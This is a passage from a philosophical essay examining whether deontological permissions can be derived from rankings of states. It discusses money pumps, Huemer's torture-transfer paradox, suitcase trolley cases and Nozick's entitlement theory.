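Broome's point about language also doesn't apply to the argument's own ranking, because we stipulated that B "ranks at least as high as" A when it is acceptable to change A into B. Dorr and colleagues allow that people can introduce new expressions of this form that break the usual rules, so calling the relation a ranking doesn't make it transitive.

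### Small improvements and unranked options

Handfield argues that if outcomes have no degree of goodness of their own, then either betterness is not transitive or some outcomes are unranked. If betterness were both transitive and complete, we could give each outcome a number that matched its rank, and that number would function much like a degree of goodness. He prefers to keep transitivity and give up completeness, because many philosophers already accept unranked outcomes and very few accept that betterness can run in a circle.

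The main argument for unranked outcomes is the *small-improvement argument*, which Dorr and colleagues trace to Ronald de Sousa in 1974. They discuss it as an argument about one person's preferences between careers, but it works for moral choices too. Suppose a guardian must choose a school for an orphaned child. One school is excellent at music, the other at science, and neither seems better for the child overall. The music school then offers a $100 grant for books, which makes a place there better than it was before. If the two schools had been equally good, the grant would have made the music school better than the science school. But $100 hardly seems enough to do that. So the schools were not equally good, and since neither was better, they were unranked.

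A gap in the ranking of schools makes acceptability either intransitive or incomplete, depending on what the guardian may do with unranked options. Suppose she may move the child whenever the new place is no worse than the old one. Then she may move the child from Music with the grant to Science, and from Science to Music without the grant, but not directly from Music with the grant to Music without it. Acceptability is complete but not transitive, as in Kamm's case. Now suppose she may move the child only to a place that is at least as good. Then she may not move the child from either school to the other, so acceptability is transitive but not complete.

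Dorr and colleagues deny that there are such gaps. Their principle of *Comparability* says, roughly, that if two things have a place in a comparison, either one has more of the quality being compared or they have it equally. Their evidence is that certain inferences seem plainly valid. For example, if Grana Padano isn't as good as Parmesan, Parmesan must be better, and if algebra isn't more difficult than geometry, geometry must be at least as difficult. Both inferences would be invalid if it were possible for neither of two things to be at least as good, or as difficult, as the other.

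They extend this to preferences. They argue that to prefer vanilla to chocolate is to like it more, and that it sounds incoherent to say someone likes vanilla more but doesn't prefer it. In Irish, the natural way to say you prefer tea to coffee is to say that tea is "better with me". If preferring is liking more, Comparability makes everyone's preferences complete, including those of irrational people.

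On this view, the guardian choosing between schools confuses not knowing which is better with there being no answer. "Better" is also vague, so she may be entitled to say only that neither school is *definitely* better. Both diagnoses are plausible for many hard choices. The examples about cheese and algebra are less decisive than they look, since a sceptic can say that we make such inferences only where we already assume the two things are comparable. Dorr and colleagues acknowledge that most philosophers who have considered Comparability reject it, and that some readers will treat its surprising consequences as further evidence against it.

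Comparability is about which of two things is better, not about which changes are acceptable. In the example of the stolen gold, the deontologist's values can be complete even though her permissions have a gap.

### A money pump with three options

If the guardian thinks the schools are unranked, she may face a *money pump*, a series of choices that each seem reasonable but together leave her worse off with no compensating gain. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) covers such arguments. The argument against incomplete preferences needs only three options.

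The child starts with a place at Music with the grant. The guardian can keep it or switch to Science. If she switches, she can then stay with Science or switch to Music without the grant. She has no preference between Music with the grant and Science, or between Science and Music without the grant, so she may make each switch. If she makes both, the child ends up with a place at Music and $100 less than at the start.

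Peterdjones's complaint that solvency has nothing to do with ethics is less effective here, because the guardian is losing somebody else's money. But this money pump is weaker than one against circular preferences. Someone with circular preferences prefers each new option to the last and so has a reason to make every switch. The guardian's incomplete preferences permit the loss but give her no such reason.

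She can also avoid it by keeping what she has when the options are unranked, as Handfield suggests. She would then refuse the first switch and keep the grant. But suppose the child starts at Music without the grant, and the only way to get it is to switch to Science and then back. A guardian who follows this rule will refuse the first switch, so the child will never get the grant.

A more flexible rule takes earlier choices into account. The guardian may switch between unranked options, but she must never accept a place worse than one she has given up. If she has given up Music with the grant to take Science, she must refuse Music without the grant. If the child started at Science, she may accept Music without the grant. If the child started at Music without the grant, she may switch to Science and then to Music with the grant. This rule prevents the loss, allows the gain, and doesn't require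 her to rank the schools.

It does require her to remember where the child was before, because that determines whether she may move the child from Science to Music without the grant. There is therefore no single verdict on that pair of states. Anyone who defends incomplete preferences this way has to give up the endpoint assumption as well as completeness. Deontologists may accept this, since they already think that whether you may take a bicycle from your neighbour's shed depends on how the bicycle got there.

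## Whether two wrong acts can add up to a right one

The two-wrongs rule is the condition that ensures every pair of states is ranked. Sawin defended it in 2011 with his dialogue about two buttons. The deontologist refuses to press the first button, sees Omega press it anyway, and then refuses to press a second that would undo the wrong and improve the world. When another member asked for an example, Sawin suggested Gates's money and the cookies. But in that case the second button would give Gates his money back, and a sensible deontologist might well press it.

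Huemer (2009), in *A Paradox for Weak Deontology*, had already described a case in which it makes more sense to refuse both acts. Two prisoners, Anton and Bruno, are each in pain at level 3. The first button raises Anton's pain to 4 and lowers Bruno's to 1. The second then raises Bruno's by one and lowers Anton's by two, leaving both at 2. Someone who thinks it wrong to hurt one innocent person to spare another slightly more pain will refuse to press either button. Yet she would willingly press a single button that lowered both men's pain from 3 to 2.

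Even with these details, the dialogue doesn't show that she contradicts herself. Omega presses the first button, so she never does two wrong things, and Sawin's principle was about one agent who does both wrong acts. In Huemer's version one person does both, and he precisely states the principles he needs.

### Two principles about acts

Huemer argues against *Weak Deontology*, the view that it is wrong to harm a person in certain ways, even to produce a greater but comparable benefit for others. A benefit is comparable if it is the same kind as the harm and roughly the same size. The view is weak because it leaves open whether an enormous benefit could justify the harm. It also doesn't specify which ways of harming are wrong. Most people think that a bystander may switch a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, but that a surgeon may not kill a healthy patient to give his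 organs to five others. Weak Deontology requires only that the two cases differ morally, and philosophers disagree about why they do.

Huemer then introduces two formal principles. One, *Individuation Independence*, is that whether some behaviour is permissible can't depend on whether it counts as one action or several. He borrows the idea from Galileo's objection to Aristotle, who thought that heavier bodies fall faster. If a musket ball is tied to a cannon ball and the two count as one object, that object is heavier than the cannon ball alone and should fall faster. If they count as two objects, the musket ball should slow the cannon ball down. But how fast they fall can't depend on whether we count them as one object or two.

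According to the other principle, which he calls *Two Wrongs*, if it is wrong to do X, and wrong to do Y given that one does X, then it is wrong to do both. We can call this the *rule for acts* to distinguish it from the two-wrongs rule, which is about states.

The clause "given that one does X" is needed for cases like this one. Sam has to defuse a bomb by cutting a red wire and a blue wire at the same moment. If he cuts only one, the bomb kills him and several bystanders. So it is wrong to cut either wire alone, but not wrong to cut both. Without the clause, the rule would imply that cutting both is wrong, so Sam would have to leave the bomb armed. With it, we ask whether he may cut the blue wire given that he is cutting the red one, and he must. Sawin's informal statement had no such clause, and a bomb that allowed a second's delay between the two cuts would be a counterexample to it.

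A consequentialist who thinks that only the best available option is right automatically obeys the rule for acts. If it is wrong to do Y given X, then doing X without Y has a better outcome than doing both. Doing both is therefore not the best option, so it is wrong.

### Mary and the two dials

In the full case, which Huemer calls *Torture Transfer*, Mary works at a prison where others are unjustly torturing Anton and Bruno with electric currents. (He calls the men A and B.) She can't stop the torture, but she can turn two dials. Counting a loss as negative and a gain as positive, their effects are:

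| | Effect on Anton | Effect on Bruno |
|---|---|---|
| First dial | −1 | +2 |
| Second dial | +2 | −1 |
| Both dials | +1 | +1 |

Mary turns the first dial and immediately afterwards the second. Huemer's argument about her has six steps:

1. If it is wrong to do X, and wrong to do Y given that one does X, then it is wrong to do both.
2. If Weak Deontology is true, it is wrong to turn the first dial.
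3. If Weak Deontology is true, it is wrong to turn the second dial given that Mary turns the first.
4. So if Weak Deontology is true, it is wrong to turn both.
5. But it is not wrong to turn both.
6. So Weak Deontology is false.

Step 2 is plausible because Anton doesn't deserve pain and hasn't agreed to it, and Mary increases his pain only to spare Bruno. Huemer adds that we can build the machines so that Bruno gets relief only if somebody takes the extra current. In that version, Mary uses Anton as a means rather than merely harming him as a side effect. Step 3 rests on the same reasoning with the two men swapped.

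To support step 5, Huemer points out that turning both dials helps both prisoners and has no morally relevant effect on anyone else. If turning a single dial had the same result, it would surely be permissible for Mary to turn it, and he finds it absurd that she would act wrongly just because she has to turn two.

Individuation Independence isn't one of the six steps, but it rules out one reply to the argument. A deontologist might deny that turning both dials is itself an act, so that there are only two turns, each wrong, and no further act to approve of. Her verdict would then depend on how we count actions, which Individuation Independence forbids.

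The argument works with any two acts that fit the pattern in the table, not only those involving the dials. To answer it, the deontologist has to maintain that no such pair of acts is possible, because an objection specific to electric currents would leave the other pairs untouched.

A consequentialist who adds up the pain has no difficulty here. The first turn lowers the total from 6 to 5 and the second lowers it from 5 to 4, so each turn is right and so is the pair. Huemer calls this the only natural solution. He also admits that consequentialism has well-known problems, such as what it implies about the surgeon, and he concludes only that people with strong deontological intuitions should take it seriously.

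### What separates the rule for acts from the rule for states

The morality in the gold example violates the two-wrongs rule but satisfies the rule for acts. The first theft is wrong, the second is wrong given the first, and committing both is wrong. This does not seem paradoxical, since a person who steals twice has done wrong twice.

The problem with states arises only if we treat the two thefts together as the same change as leaving the gold where it was, because both begin and end with Yudkowsky having it. The same is true of the cookie example. If both seizures of the money are wrong, as Sawin said, we can still consistently approve of baking cookies and handing them out, because that is a different course of action.

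We can now see what the two-wrongs rule consists of. Suppose that changing A into B is unacceptable, and so is changing B into C. By the rule for acts, it is wrong to make both changes one after the other. Together they turn A into C. If the first and last states alone settle the verdict, then every other way of turning A into C is wrong as well, which is what the two-wrongs rule requires. The rule for states is therefore what we get by adding the endpoint assumption to the rule for acts. (Huemer's clause needs no separate mention in it, because the second change already starts from the state in which the first one ends.)

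Sawin claimed that his principle was closer to logic than to morals. This fairly describes the rule for acts, which a deontologist can accept without ranking any two states, but not the endpoint assumption. The proof of completeness needs both the rule and the assumption.

Mary's case is harder for deontologists than the gold case, because in her case they can't comfortably say that doing both acts is wrong. But one of Huemer's two grounds for step 5 relies on a limited form of the endpoint assumption. When he compares the two dials with a single dial that has the same result, he assumes that the same change in pain deserves the same verdict. Someone who thinks that a gift and a theft can start from the same state and end in the same state need not accept that in general. They may say that Mary is permitted to turn the single dial but not the pair.

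Huemer's other, stronger reason is that both men end up in less pain and nobody is made worse off. If Mary leaves the dials alone out of respect for Anton's and Bruno's rights, they are the only people who suffer as a result. Huemer expects deontologists to attack step 2 or step 3 instead, and he considers several ways they might do so.

### Consent, compensation and the plan as a whole

Consent often affects whether an act is wrong, so a deontologist may appeal to it first. Anton would not agree to the first turn alone, but he might agree if Mary also turns the second dial, and Bruno might agree to the second turn if she also makes the first. If both consent on these terms, neither turn wrongs anyone, and the paradox disappears.

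Huemer replies that the prisoners might not cooperate. Anton could say that he accepts the pair of turns but not the first turn, even as part of the pair, and Bruno could say the same about the second. This is irrational, but if permission depends on what they say, Mary may turn both dials although she may not turn either one, even if she also turns the other. The problem can also arise with rational prisoners. Anton may be so indignant at being in the machine that he will agree only to what is best for him, which is turning the second dial alone, while Bruno will agree only to turning the first. If Mary needs their consent, she must then do nothing, though each man would prefer both turns to neither. Huemer compares this to someone who would rather be punched than shot by a mugger but consents to neither.

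The version with indignant prisoners is less damaging to deontologists than the version with irrational ones. Deontologists already believe that a patient may refuse treatment that would do him good, so they could accept that Mary must leave the dials alone when the prisoners refuse, and reject step 5 for that version. This is uncomfortable to accept, because each man's refusal also keeps the other in pain.

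Another objection is that the second turn doesn't harm Bruno, since his pain has fallen overall. Huemer answers with the case of Jane, a sadist who finds a torture machine that is breaking down, so that the victim's pain is steadily falling. She turns up the current to make it fall more slowly. Jane plainly harms the victim, even though he is in less pain by the end. But Jane causes none of her victim's relief, whereas Mary causes all of Bruno's. The example shows that a person can harm someone whose pain is falling, but it doesn't settle whether we should judge Mary by each of her contributions to Bruno's pain or by their sum.

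Huemer doubts that the second turn compensates Anton for the first if Mary would have turned each dial regardless of the other. Even if it does, he says, it is wrong to compensate one person at the expense of another innocent person. If you have stolen $100 from one man, you may not steal $50 from another to pay him back, even if that would somehow make up for his whole loss. A critic might object that Bruno gained two units from the first dial, whereas the man who loses the $50 gained nothing from the earlier theft. Huemer thinks this makes no difference, because you may not punch someone in the nose just after doing him a favour, even if he comes out ahead.

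The reply that Huemer considers most promising looks at the plan as a whole. An act that would otherwise be wrong may be permissible if it belongs to a set of acts that leaves everyone concerned better off. As it stands, this would let you save a man's life and then beat him up, since he is still better off than if he had died. Huemer repairs it by requiring that each act in the set be essential to the benefit for everyone. He still finds it ad hoc, and he tests it with a series of cases:

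- Another guard has injured Anton, so that his pain is at 4 and Bruno's at 1. Mary has one dial, which will bring both to 2. A deontologist will say that she may not turn it, because that would hurt Bruno for Anton's benefit.
- Everything is the same, but Mary has lost her memory and doesn't know whether she or the other guard caused the injury. Huemer finds it implausible that she must investigate before she can know whether to turn the dial.
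- Anton's pain comes from somebody's having turned a dial that hurt him and helped Bruno. Again Mary can't remember whether it was her.
- Mary turns the first dial and leaves her job. Ten years later, in another prison, she comes across the same two men in the same situation and turns only the second. Both acts seem wrong, and Huemer asks why they should become right if we shorten the delay to one second.

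He also draws on a case from Judith Jarvis Thomson. A surgeon has poisoned five patients, repents, and could now save them with the organs of a sixth. If he does nothing, he will have murdered five people, but it would still be wrong for him to kill the sixth. So a wrong you did earlier may give you special duties to your victims, but it doesn't allow you to fulfil them by harming someone else.

These cases are good evidence that a lucky fit between two separate acts doesn't excuse either of them, but weaker evidence about two acts planned together. When Mary turned the first dial ten years ago, she sacrificed Anton for Bruno and intended nothing further. When she turns both dials within a second, she intends from the start that both men should gain. Her intention then matters, not the delay, and many deontologists think on independent grounds that intentions affect what is permissible. Appealing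 to her intention doesn't violate Individuation Independence, since we can describe that intention in the same way whether we count one action or two.

If we accept the reply, we can't give a single verdict on the change from "Anton 4, Bruno 1" to "Anton 2, Bruno 2". Mary may make that change if it completes her plan, but not if she finds the men already at 4 and 1. If she has forgotten how they got there, she has to find out before she can tell whether the change is permitted. That sounds strange for pain, though it is normal for property.

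In the blog post *Should Deontologists Assist With Wrongdoing?*, Matthew Adelstein describes Huemer as a deontologist without a good solution to his own puzzle. Adelstein splits the plan between two perpetrators. One can lower the first victim's pain by two units while raising the second victim's by one, and the other can do the reverse. Neither can act unless you press a button, whose only effect is to let them act. If you press it, each will do something that deontologists call wrong, but both victims will end up better off. Adelstein argues that you should press it, and that you should never do something whose only effect is to enable serious wrongs. He concludes that the perpetrators' acts can't be wrong.

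A deontologist can give up the principle about enabling. The principle seems obvious when we think of buying a knife for a murderer, whose victim ends up worse off, but pressing the button leaves no such victim. Adelstein accepts that deontologists can reply this way, but thinks giving up the principle is a serious drawback.

One of his readers objected that utilitarians have the same problem. Two groups of customers might boycott a restaurant over its eggs. Either boycott alone would only leave the restaurant with less money for smaller reforms, while both together would make it change its supplier. Each group would act badly by boycotting alone, yet it would be good to get both to boycott. But each boycott does good if the other also happens, so they resemble Sam's wires. Mary's dials are different, because on Weak Deontology each turn is wrong even if she also makes the other.

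### Undoing a wrong act

Adelstein (2024), in *For Pushing Large Men Off Bridges*, builds a separate argument on the idea of undoing an earlier act, as Omega's second button was supposed to do. He starts with a familiar example, in which you can save five people from a train only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. Deontologists say you may not push him. Adelstein proposes that if you have done something wrong and it hasn't yet had any effects, you should undo it. So if you have pushed the man and the train is still some way off, you should haul him back up and let the five die.

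Some deontologists might agree to that, so Adelstein changes the example. The falling man now also lands on a button that throws the five people clear of the track. To undo the push, you would have to put him back on the bridge and the five back in front of the train. Adelstein thinks this would obviously be wrong, and concludes that the push can't have been wrong. He makes the case more vivid by supposing that the train takes a hundred years to arrive, that all six people are in comas, and that you could reverse everything after ninety-five years.

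Applied to states, his principle comes very close to assuming what the two-wrongs rule is meant to prove. Whenever changing A into B is wrong, the principle makes it right to change B back into A. No pair of states could then have a wrong change in each direction, which is what completeness requires. A deontologist has an ordinary reason to resist. Pushing the man is wrong because it kills him, and reversing the push is wrong because it moves five people who are now safe into the path of a train. Adelstein says the reversal comes before the push has affected anyone, but the five people are no longer on the track.

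### The people in the suitcases

In Mary's case, two acts that seem wrong add up to one that seems right, but in Caspar Hare's examples, acts that seem right add up to one that deontologists think wrong. In *Should We Wish Well to All?* (2016), Hare starts from the thought that it is fine to act in an individual's expected interests when you are dealing only with her. But several dealings with individuals can make up a dealing with a group. He concludes that you should do what is in everybody's expected interests, even where a constraint forbids it. His earlier book *The Limits of Kindness* also discusses "opaque" cases, in which you know how many people an act will help or harm but not which ones.

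Adelstein's May 2026 post *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* presents one of these cases, along with several from Kacper Kowalczyk's paper *People in Suitcases*. Ada, Ben and Cal (A, B and C in the post) are each in a closed suitcase. One suitcase is on a footbridge and two are on the track below, but you don't know who is where. If you do nothing, a train will kill the two people on the track. If you push the suitcase off the bridge, it will stop the train, but the person inside will die. Each person's risk of death is two in three if you do nothing and one in three if you push.

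The next step adds a second track beside the first, with its own train and footbridge and three suitcases full of sand in the matching places. There are three buttons, one for each person. Ada's button swaps her suitcase with the matching one on the second track and topples whatever is on the second footbridge, which stops the second train. She now dies only if she was on the bridge, so her risk of death falls from two in three to one in three. The button makes no difference to Ben or Cal. Surely you should press it, and then press Ben's and Cal's for the same reason. But pressing all three does what the deontologist said you may not do, only less directly. Everyone ends up on the second track, the person on the bridge falls, and the other two are safe.

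This case challenges transitivity, whereas Huemer's challenges the two-wrongs rule. Each press is acceptable, yet the deontologist rejects the result of all three. She ranks pressing Ada's button above pressing none, pressing Ada's and Ben's above pressing only Ada's, pressing all three above pressing just those two, and pressing none above pressing all three. These strict rankings form a cycle, which no complete ordering can preserve.

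The deontologist might look for a difference between the presses that lets her accept Ada's button and object to Ben's. When Ada moves across alone, the suitcases below her hold only sand, so if she falls, her death saves nobody. Once Ben has moved too, one of them may fall and shield the other, which is closer to what constraints against using people forbid. But Ben's button halves his risk and leaves Ada's unchanged, so refusing to press it would leave him in greater danger without benefiting anyone.

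Kowalczyk's *Timer Case*, as Adelstein reports it, turns the circle into a loss. A timer now controls the swaps, and you can stop it at any of these times:

| When you stop the timer | Who moves to the second track |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Nobody, and whoever survives suffers mild trauma |
| 12:30 | Ada, Ben and Cal |
| 13:00 | Ada and Ben |
| 13:30 | Ada |
| Never | Nobody |

Suppose the deontologist thinks ahead. If the timer were still running at 13:30, she would stop it for Ada's sake. If it were still running at 13:00, she would stop it then, because that would help Ben too, and at 12:30 she would stop it because that would also help Cal. But stopping it at 12:30 amounts to the push that she rejects. So she stops it at 12:00 to avoid that, and the survivor suffers a trauma he would have escaped if she had never touched the timer.

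This has the same structure as the guardian's money pump, and a similar remedy. She can decide at the start to stop the timer at 13:00 and keep to her decision. Kowalczyk objects that at 12:30 she must then pass up a chance to halve Cal's risk without making anyone worse off. That is true, but it is the same sacrifice she makes when she refuses Ben's button, not an additional one. A reader of the post replied that a deontologist has never promised to do what is better for people in expectation, so the objection only restates her view. The reply is fair for the original push, which kills somebody, but less convincing for a single button that reduces one person's risk without changing anyone else's.

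Other deontologists accept the push while everyone is in a suitcase, because it is in everyone's interest as far as anyone can tell, and reject it only when they can see whom they would kill. Kowalczyk has a case against them too. It is 12:00, the train arrives at 13:15, and by 13:00 all three people will have looked out of their suitcases. You can push at 12:00 or 13:00, but if you push at 12:00, the two survivors will hear an hour of screaming. A deontologist of this kind knows that by 13:00 she will see who is on the bridge and refuse to push, so she pushes at 12:00, although pushing later would be better for the survivors.

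Here too she can make a plan and stick to it, pushing at 13:00 because at noon that was the best plan for everyone. Whether she may push the person in front of her then depends on what she decided before she could see him. Kowalczyk asks how far back such plans can reach. Thirty years ago, before anyone knew who would be on which bridge, it may have been in everyone's interest for her to push people off bridges today. If that is enough to permit pushing, little remains of the original constraint.

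According to the 2026 post, Hare also argues that if it matters whether you know who is in the suitcase, it should matter how much you know. He imagines a crack through which you can see the occupant's ear. Seeing an ear hardly seems enough to make pushing wrong, but neither does seeing any particular further detail. Adelstein's 2024 post adds, drawing on a paper by Ryan Doody, that a deontologist who thinks this knowledge matters would have reason to blind herself before the suitcases open, so that she could still save the others.

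Kowalczyk's *Shuffle Case* removes the uncertainty. Everyone can see who is where. Ada, Ben and Cal take turns on the footbridge in that order, and then Ada returns. During each of the first three turns, you can push whoever is on the bridge or leave, which stops the rotation. When Ada returns, you can only let the train pass. Each option faces an objection that favours the option in the next row, and the objection to the last option favours the first.

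| Option | Who dies | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Wait until Ada is back on the bridge | Ben and Cal | Pushing Cal would save Ben and cost no further life |
| Push Cal | Cal | It uses Cal as a means, and you could leave instead |
| Leave while Cal is on the bridge | Ada and Ben | Pushing Ben would save Ada and cost no further life |
| Push Ben | Ben | It uses Ben as a means, and you could leave instead |
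| Leave while Ben is on the bridge | Ada and Cal | Pushing Ada would save Cal and cost no further life |
| Push Ada | Ada | It uses Ada as a means, and you could leave instead |
| Leave at the very start | Ben and Cal | Waiting would spare Ada a mild trauma |

If an act is permissible only when no such objection applies to it, nothing you can do is permissible. The weak point is the objection in the first row. Cal dies whether you wait or push him, but he isn't doomed, because he would live if you left while he is on the bridge. A deontologist can therefore say that pushing Cal is wrong whatever you would otherwise have done, and that you may wait.

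Adelstein makes this harder to say by supposing that it hurts less to fall from the bridge than to be hit on the track. Pushing Cal is then better for both Ben and Cal than waiting, and no worse for Ada. Cal could remove the objection by agreeing to the push. But he may refuse, because he would rather you left while he was safe on the bridge. He is then like the indignant Anton, who would agree only to the dial that was best for himself.

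## Whether the first and last states settle if a change is acceptable

The two-wrongs rule depends on the endpoint assumption, which Peterdjones attacked in 2011. He wrote that a transition may be acceptable because it follows certain rules, respects certain rights or arises from certain intentions. We may still be able to order the states, but we would be deriving the order from the acceptable transitions, so it couldn't explain why they are acceptable, just as a football league table is derived from match results and can't explain them.

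Rawling's *Deontology* describes three cases in which intentions matter. The doctor of a suffering, terminally ill patient could kill him intentionally, let the illness kill him, or relieve his pain with a dose of morphine that the doctor knows is lethal. A deontologist might forbid the intentional killing and permit the other two. If the last state includes only what follows the doctor's choice, it is the same in all three cases, because the patient is dead. Someone who judges by the first and last states alone must therefore treat the cases alike, unless she includes the doctor's act in the last state.

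### Simpler to talk about states

Sawin replied that if we can derive the properties of transitions from the properties of states, it is much simpler to talk about good states than about good transitions. Peterdjones answered that simplicity was irrelevant because they were discussing what is right, not the most efficient way to work it out.

Sawin was right that states can be simpler than changes. Ten states allow 90 changes, and a single ranking of the ten settles all 90. But a short way of predicting verdicts may not give the reason for them. Suppose a library refuses to lend its rare books, and these happen to be the only books that weigh more than two kilos. A new assistant could apply the policy perfectly by weighing each book, but weight isn't why the library refuses to lend them.

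Peterdjones may still have dismissed simplicity too quickly. Scientists often treat it as some evidence for a theory, and if two moral theories gave the same verdicts, the simpler one might be the more likely explanation. But Sawin's claim is conditional. Simplicity can help us choose between explanations only once we know that states can reproduce the verdicts on transitions, and it gives us no reason to believe that they can.

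One could also rank acts. Hansson (2002), in *Semantics for more plausible deontic logics*, builds a logic of obligation on a preference relation between actions, in which any action better than a permitted one is also permitted. He starts by taking the ranking of actions as basic, and later shows how to derive such a ranking from a ranking of the complete alternatives open to a person, for instance by comparing the worst alternative in which each action occurs. A deontologist could similarly rank giving above stealing without deciding who should end up with the property.

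### Gifts and thefts between the same two states

To include the act, we can write P(A, x, B) for "it is acceptable to turn A into B by doing x". We can go back to R(A,B), or to Sawin's "either OK or not OK", only if the acts that turn A into B are all acceptable or all unacceptable.

Sawin's bag of gold shows what goes wrong when they aren't. He considered only thefts, but Yudkowsky and Yvain can also give each other the gold. That makes four transitions:

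| Transition | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky gives the gold to Yvain | acceptable |
| Someone steals it from Yudkowsky for Yvain | wrong |
| Yvain gives the gold to Yudkowsky | acceptable |
| Someone steals it from Yvain for Yudkowsky | wrong |

We could get a single verdict for each direction by counting a change as acceptable when at least one acceptable act achieves it. On this *lenient reading*, changes in both directions are acceptable because either man may give the gold away, so the two states tie. On the *strict reading*, a change is acceptable only if every act that achieves it is acceptable. Neither change meets this condition because each could also be achieved by theft, so the states are unranked.

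Neither reading lets us say "gift yes, theft no". If the states tie, the ranking gives no reason to object to the thefts, and if they are unranked, it forbids the gifts. A cleverer reading wouldn't help, because R has only one verdict for each direction and there are two acts that need different ones. Whatever we choose, we misjudge exactly two of the four transitions:

| How the states rank | What we get wrong |
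|---|---|
| They tie | Both thefts come out acceptable |
| They are unranked | Both gifts come out wrong |
| "Yvain has it" is higher | The theft for Yvain comes out acceptable, and the gift to Yudkowsky wrong |
| "Yudkowsky has it" is higher | The theft for Yudkowsky comes out acceptable, and the gift to Yvain wrong |

This also weakens Sawin's use of the example. He offered it as a morality that breaks the two-wrongs rule, but on the lenient reading it doesn't, because people can give gold away and so neither change is unacceptable. His Bill Gates example has the same problem, since Gates could give Alicorn his money.

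A defender of the endpoint assumption might answer that we should consider one person at a time. A burglar who doesn't own the gold can't give it away, so for him moving it from Yudkowsky to Yvain is always theft. But the same person can sometimes make a change either with consent or by theft. If Yudkowsky has given the gold to Yvain and regrets it, he can get it back by asking for it or by breaking into Yvain's house.

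The strict reading also causes trouble for reflexivity. If someone rides your bicycle without asking and returns it undamaged, the last state is the same as the first, at least as far as the bicycle is concerned. He has turned a state into itself by a wrong act. To keep reflexivity on the strict reading, we have to stipulate that going from a state to itself means leaving it alone, which excludes the secret ride. But then we are again distinguishing between acts with the same first and last states.

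### What we can reach by acceptable acts

We can extend the lenient reading to several acts in a row. A state B is *reachable* from a state A if a series of acceptable acts leads from A to B. We can count doing nothing as a series with no acts, so every state is reachable from itself. If B is reachable from A, and C from B, then C is reachable from A, because we can do the acts that lead to B and then the acts that lead to C. Reachability is therefore reflexive and transitive, which makes it a preorder.

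This requires the assumption that a series of acceptable acts is itself acceptable. Some moralities don't meet it, such as that of the guardian who remembers which school places she has given up and may refuse a switch that would have been acceptable if the child had started elsewhere. But any morality that does meet it gives us a preorder, whether it permits acts because of the Ten Commandments, property rights or a relative's instructions. So having a preorder doesn't distinguish consequentialism from its rivals. For example, Ruth's options with the ring depended on her sister's will and her nieces' ownership, and we could work them out without comparing how good it would be for each niece to have it.

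A high place in this preorder also doesn't suggest that a state is good. Suppose you own a vase. You are allowed to smash it, but no act, acceptable or not, will restore it exactly. The state with the smashed vase can be reached from the state with the whole one, but not the reverse, so it ranks strictly higher. States that are hard to leave tend to rank high in this kind of ordering, and many of them are no better than the states they replaced.

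Requiring completeness would exclude more moralities, but not every deontology. If there are only two states, one where Yudkowsky has the gold and one where Yvain has it, and each man may give the gold to the other but never steal it, then the states tie on the lenient reading and all three of Sawin's conditions hold. The ordering is complete, but it doesn't reveal the ban on theft, because every theft has the same first and last states as a permitted gift.

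### When values of states can explain values of acts

Moral judgements also come in degrees. We might say that a theft is worse than a rude remark, or give each transition a number for how good or bad it is. These numbers could come from the states if and only if we can give each state A a value v(A) such that every transition from A to B has the number v(B) − v(A).

We can give each state a value, so that every transition's number equals the value of the state it leads to minus the value of the state it leaves, exactly when the numbers sum to zero round every loop. A *loop* is a route through the states that ends where it began. If the route follows a transition backwards, we subtract that transition's number instead of adding it. For example, a walker who adds the height of every climb and subtracts the height of every descent gets zero when she returns to her front door, because each place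 has a single height.

States with values pass the test because the changes in value around any loop sum to zero. Each step adds the value of the state we enter and subtracts the value of the state we leave, and around a loop we enter each state as often as we leave it.

To prove the converse, suppose every loop sums to zero. We construct the values by choosing a state, giving it the value 0, and giving each other state the total of the numbers along some route to it. Two routes to the same state must give the same total, because going out by one and back by the other is a loop. If a transition leads from A to B, adding it to any route to A gives a route to B, so B's value is A's value plus the transition's number, as required. If no route connects some of the states, we do the same for each connected group separately.

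The two thefts fail this test. Suppose we assign −1 to each theft. If someone steals the gold from Yudkowsky for Yvain and then steals it back, the total is −2, but Yudkowsky has the gold again, as he did at the start. No values of states can match these numbers, because Yudkowsky's having the gold would have to be worth 2 less than itself.

The numbers also fail the test if we look at only one direction. Suppose a gift from Yudkowsky to Yvain is 0 and a theft for Yvain is −1. Following the gift forwards and the theft backwards makes a loop with a total of 0 − (−1) = 1. The numerical version of the endpoint assumption is the special case of this test where a loop consists of two acts with the same first and last states.

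Scores for changes can meet the endpoint assumption and still not sum to zero around a longer loop. In Temkin's fireplace example, someone could score each of these changes as +1: from no fireplace to the basic one, from the basic one to the better one, and from the better one to none. Each pair has only one score, but the scores around the loop sum to 3.

Total utilitarianism values states by the total happiness in them, so it judges a change only by the difference between the first and last totals. Suppose Ann would have 50 units of happiness over the rest of her life. If nobody else is affected, killing her painlessly counts as −50 and creating a new person who will have 50 units counts as +50, so the two together count as zero. Many people find this appalling because they think killing Ann is a wrong that creating someone else can't cancel. They are objecting to the assumption that the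 value of a change depends only on the values of the states before and after it.

Sawin's argument uses only yes-or-no verdicts, and a weaker test is enough for these. An ordering that fits the verdicts must never go down when we follow an acceptable transition forwards, and must go up whenever we follow an unacceptable one backwards. So no ordering fits if a route made of these steps includes an unacceptable transition and returns to its starting point. If there is no such route, some ordering fits, by Suzumura's theorem about extending rankings. The two thefts fail this test too, since following both backwards returns us to the start. So does a gift followed forwards combined with a theft followed backwards. Kamm's promise case fails because we can go from Lunch to Rescue to Nothing by permitted changes, then return to Lunch by following the forbidden change backwards.

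Even if a morality passes, Peterdjones's objection remains. We can calculate the climbs on a walk from the heights of the places or, once we choose a zero point, the heights from the climbs. The arithmetic doesn't show which explains the other. We know from geology that the heights explain the climbs, but we would need a separate argument that the values of states explain which changes are acceptable.

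### Nozick's theory of just holdings

Nozick, whose quotation began the 2011 exchange, had developed a theory in which transitions come first. *Distributive Justice* (Nozick 1974), an extract from his book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, asks when people are entitled to what they have (their "holdings"). His answer uses three principles. The principle of justice in acquisition covers how someone may come to own a thing nobody owned before, and the principle of justice in transfer covers gifts, sales and other exchanges. The principle of rectification covers what to do about past violations of the other two. He leaves the details of all three open.

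In a world without past injustice, you are entitled to a thing if and only if you justly acquired it when nobody owned it or received it by a just transfer from someone entitled to it. A distribution is just if everyone is entitled to what they have. In Nozick's words, "Whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just."

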